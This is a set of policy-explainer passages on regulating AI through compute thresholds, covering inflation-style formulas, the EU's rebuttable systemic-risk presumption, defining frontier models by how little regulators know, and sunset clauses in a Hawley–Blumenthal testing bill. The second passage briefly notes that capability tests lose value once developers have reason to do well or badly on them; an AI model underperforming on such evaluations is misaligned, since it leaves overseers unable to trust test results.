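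A law can adjust some thresholds by formula. According to Bill Sponsor's copy, a House bill on bank supervision would have regulators review their asset thresholds every five years to account for growth in gross domestic product. A formula could also keep the $500 million revenue threshold in line with inflation. A formula would work badly for compute thresholds, because no official statistic measures progress in training methods and researchers' estimates vary widely.

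Heim and Koessler's design, a compute threshold followed by capability tests, would still leave models below the threshold untested. The tests also become less useful once companies have a reason to do well or badly on them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that regulators need ways to notice when their measures are failing, and that replacing each failing test with a better one is not enough. Regulators could, for example, compare test results with incident reports. If models that passed the hacking tests were repeatedly used in serious attacks, the tests would need replacing.

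The EU's presumption of systemic risk is rebuttable, so a developer slightly over the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk instead of cutting its training run. This makes the jump in duties at the threshold matter less. But every case takes up the time of a small office, and large companies can better afford the lawyers and tests. The Commission itself still has to find dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

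*Legal Considerations* suggests defining frontier models partly by how little regulators know about them. American chemical law already works somewhat like this. A company needs approval to make a substance that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known chemicals. An AI model could leave the top tier once officials understood it well, so the tier would keep up with the technology without a new numerical threshold. However, someone would have to decide when a model was understood well enough, and a separate rule would have to cover models that were well understood but still dangerous, such as those that officials knew could help someone build a weapon.

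A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years, which would force Congress to look at the evidence again. But a compute threshold could be outdated well before then. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, after seven years developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the figure the EU uses to identify general-purpose models.

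Expiry also makes inaction more dangerous. If Congress were deadlocked when the seven years ran out, government testing would stop, however capable the models had become. The bill also ends the testing program without ending the rule that developers must take part in it before releasing a model. Read literally, the bill would then ban all new releases of models above the threshold. A court would probably reject that reading, but Congress should fix the wording before passing the bill.
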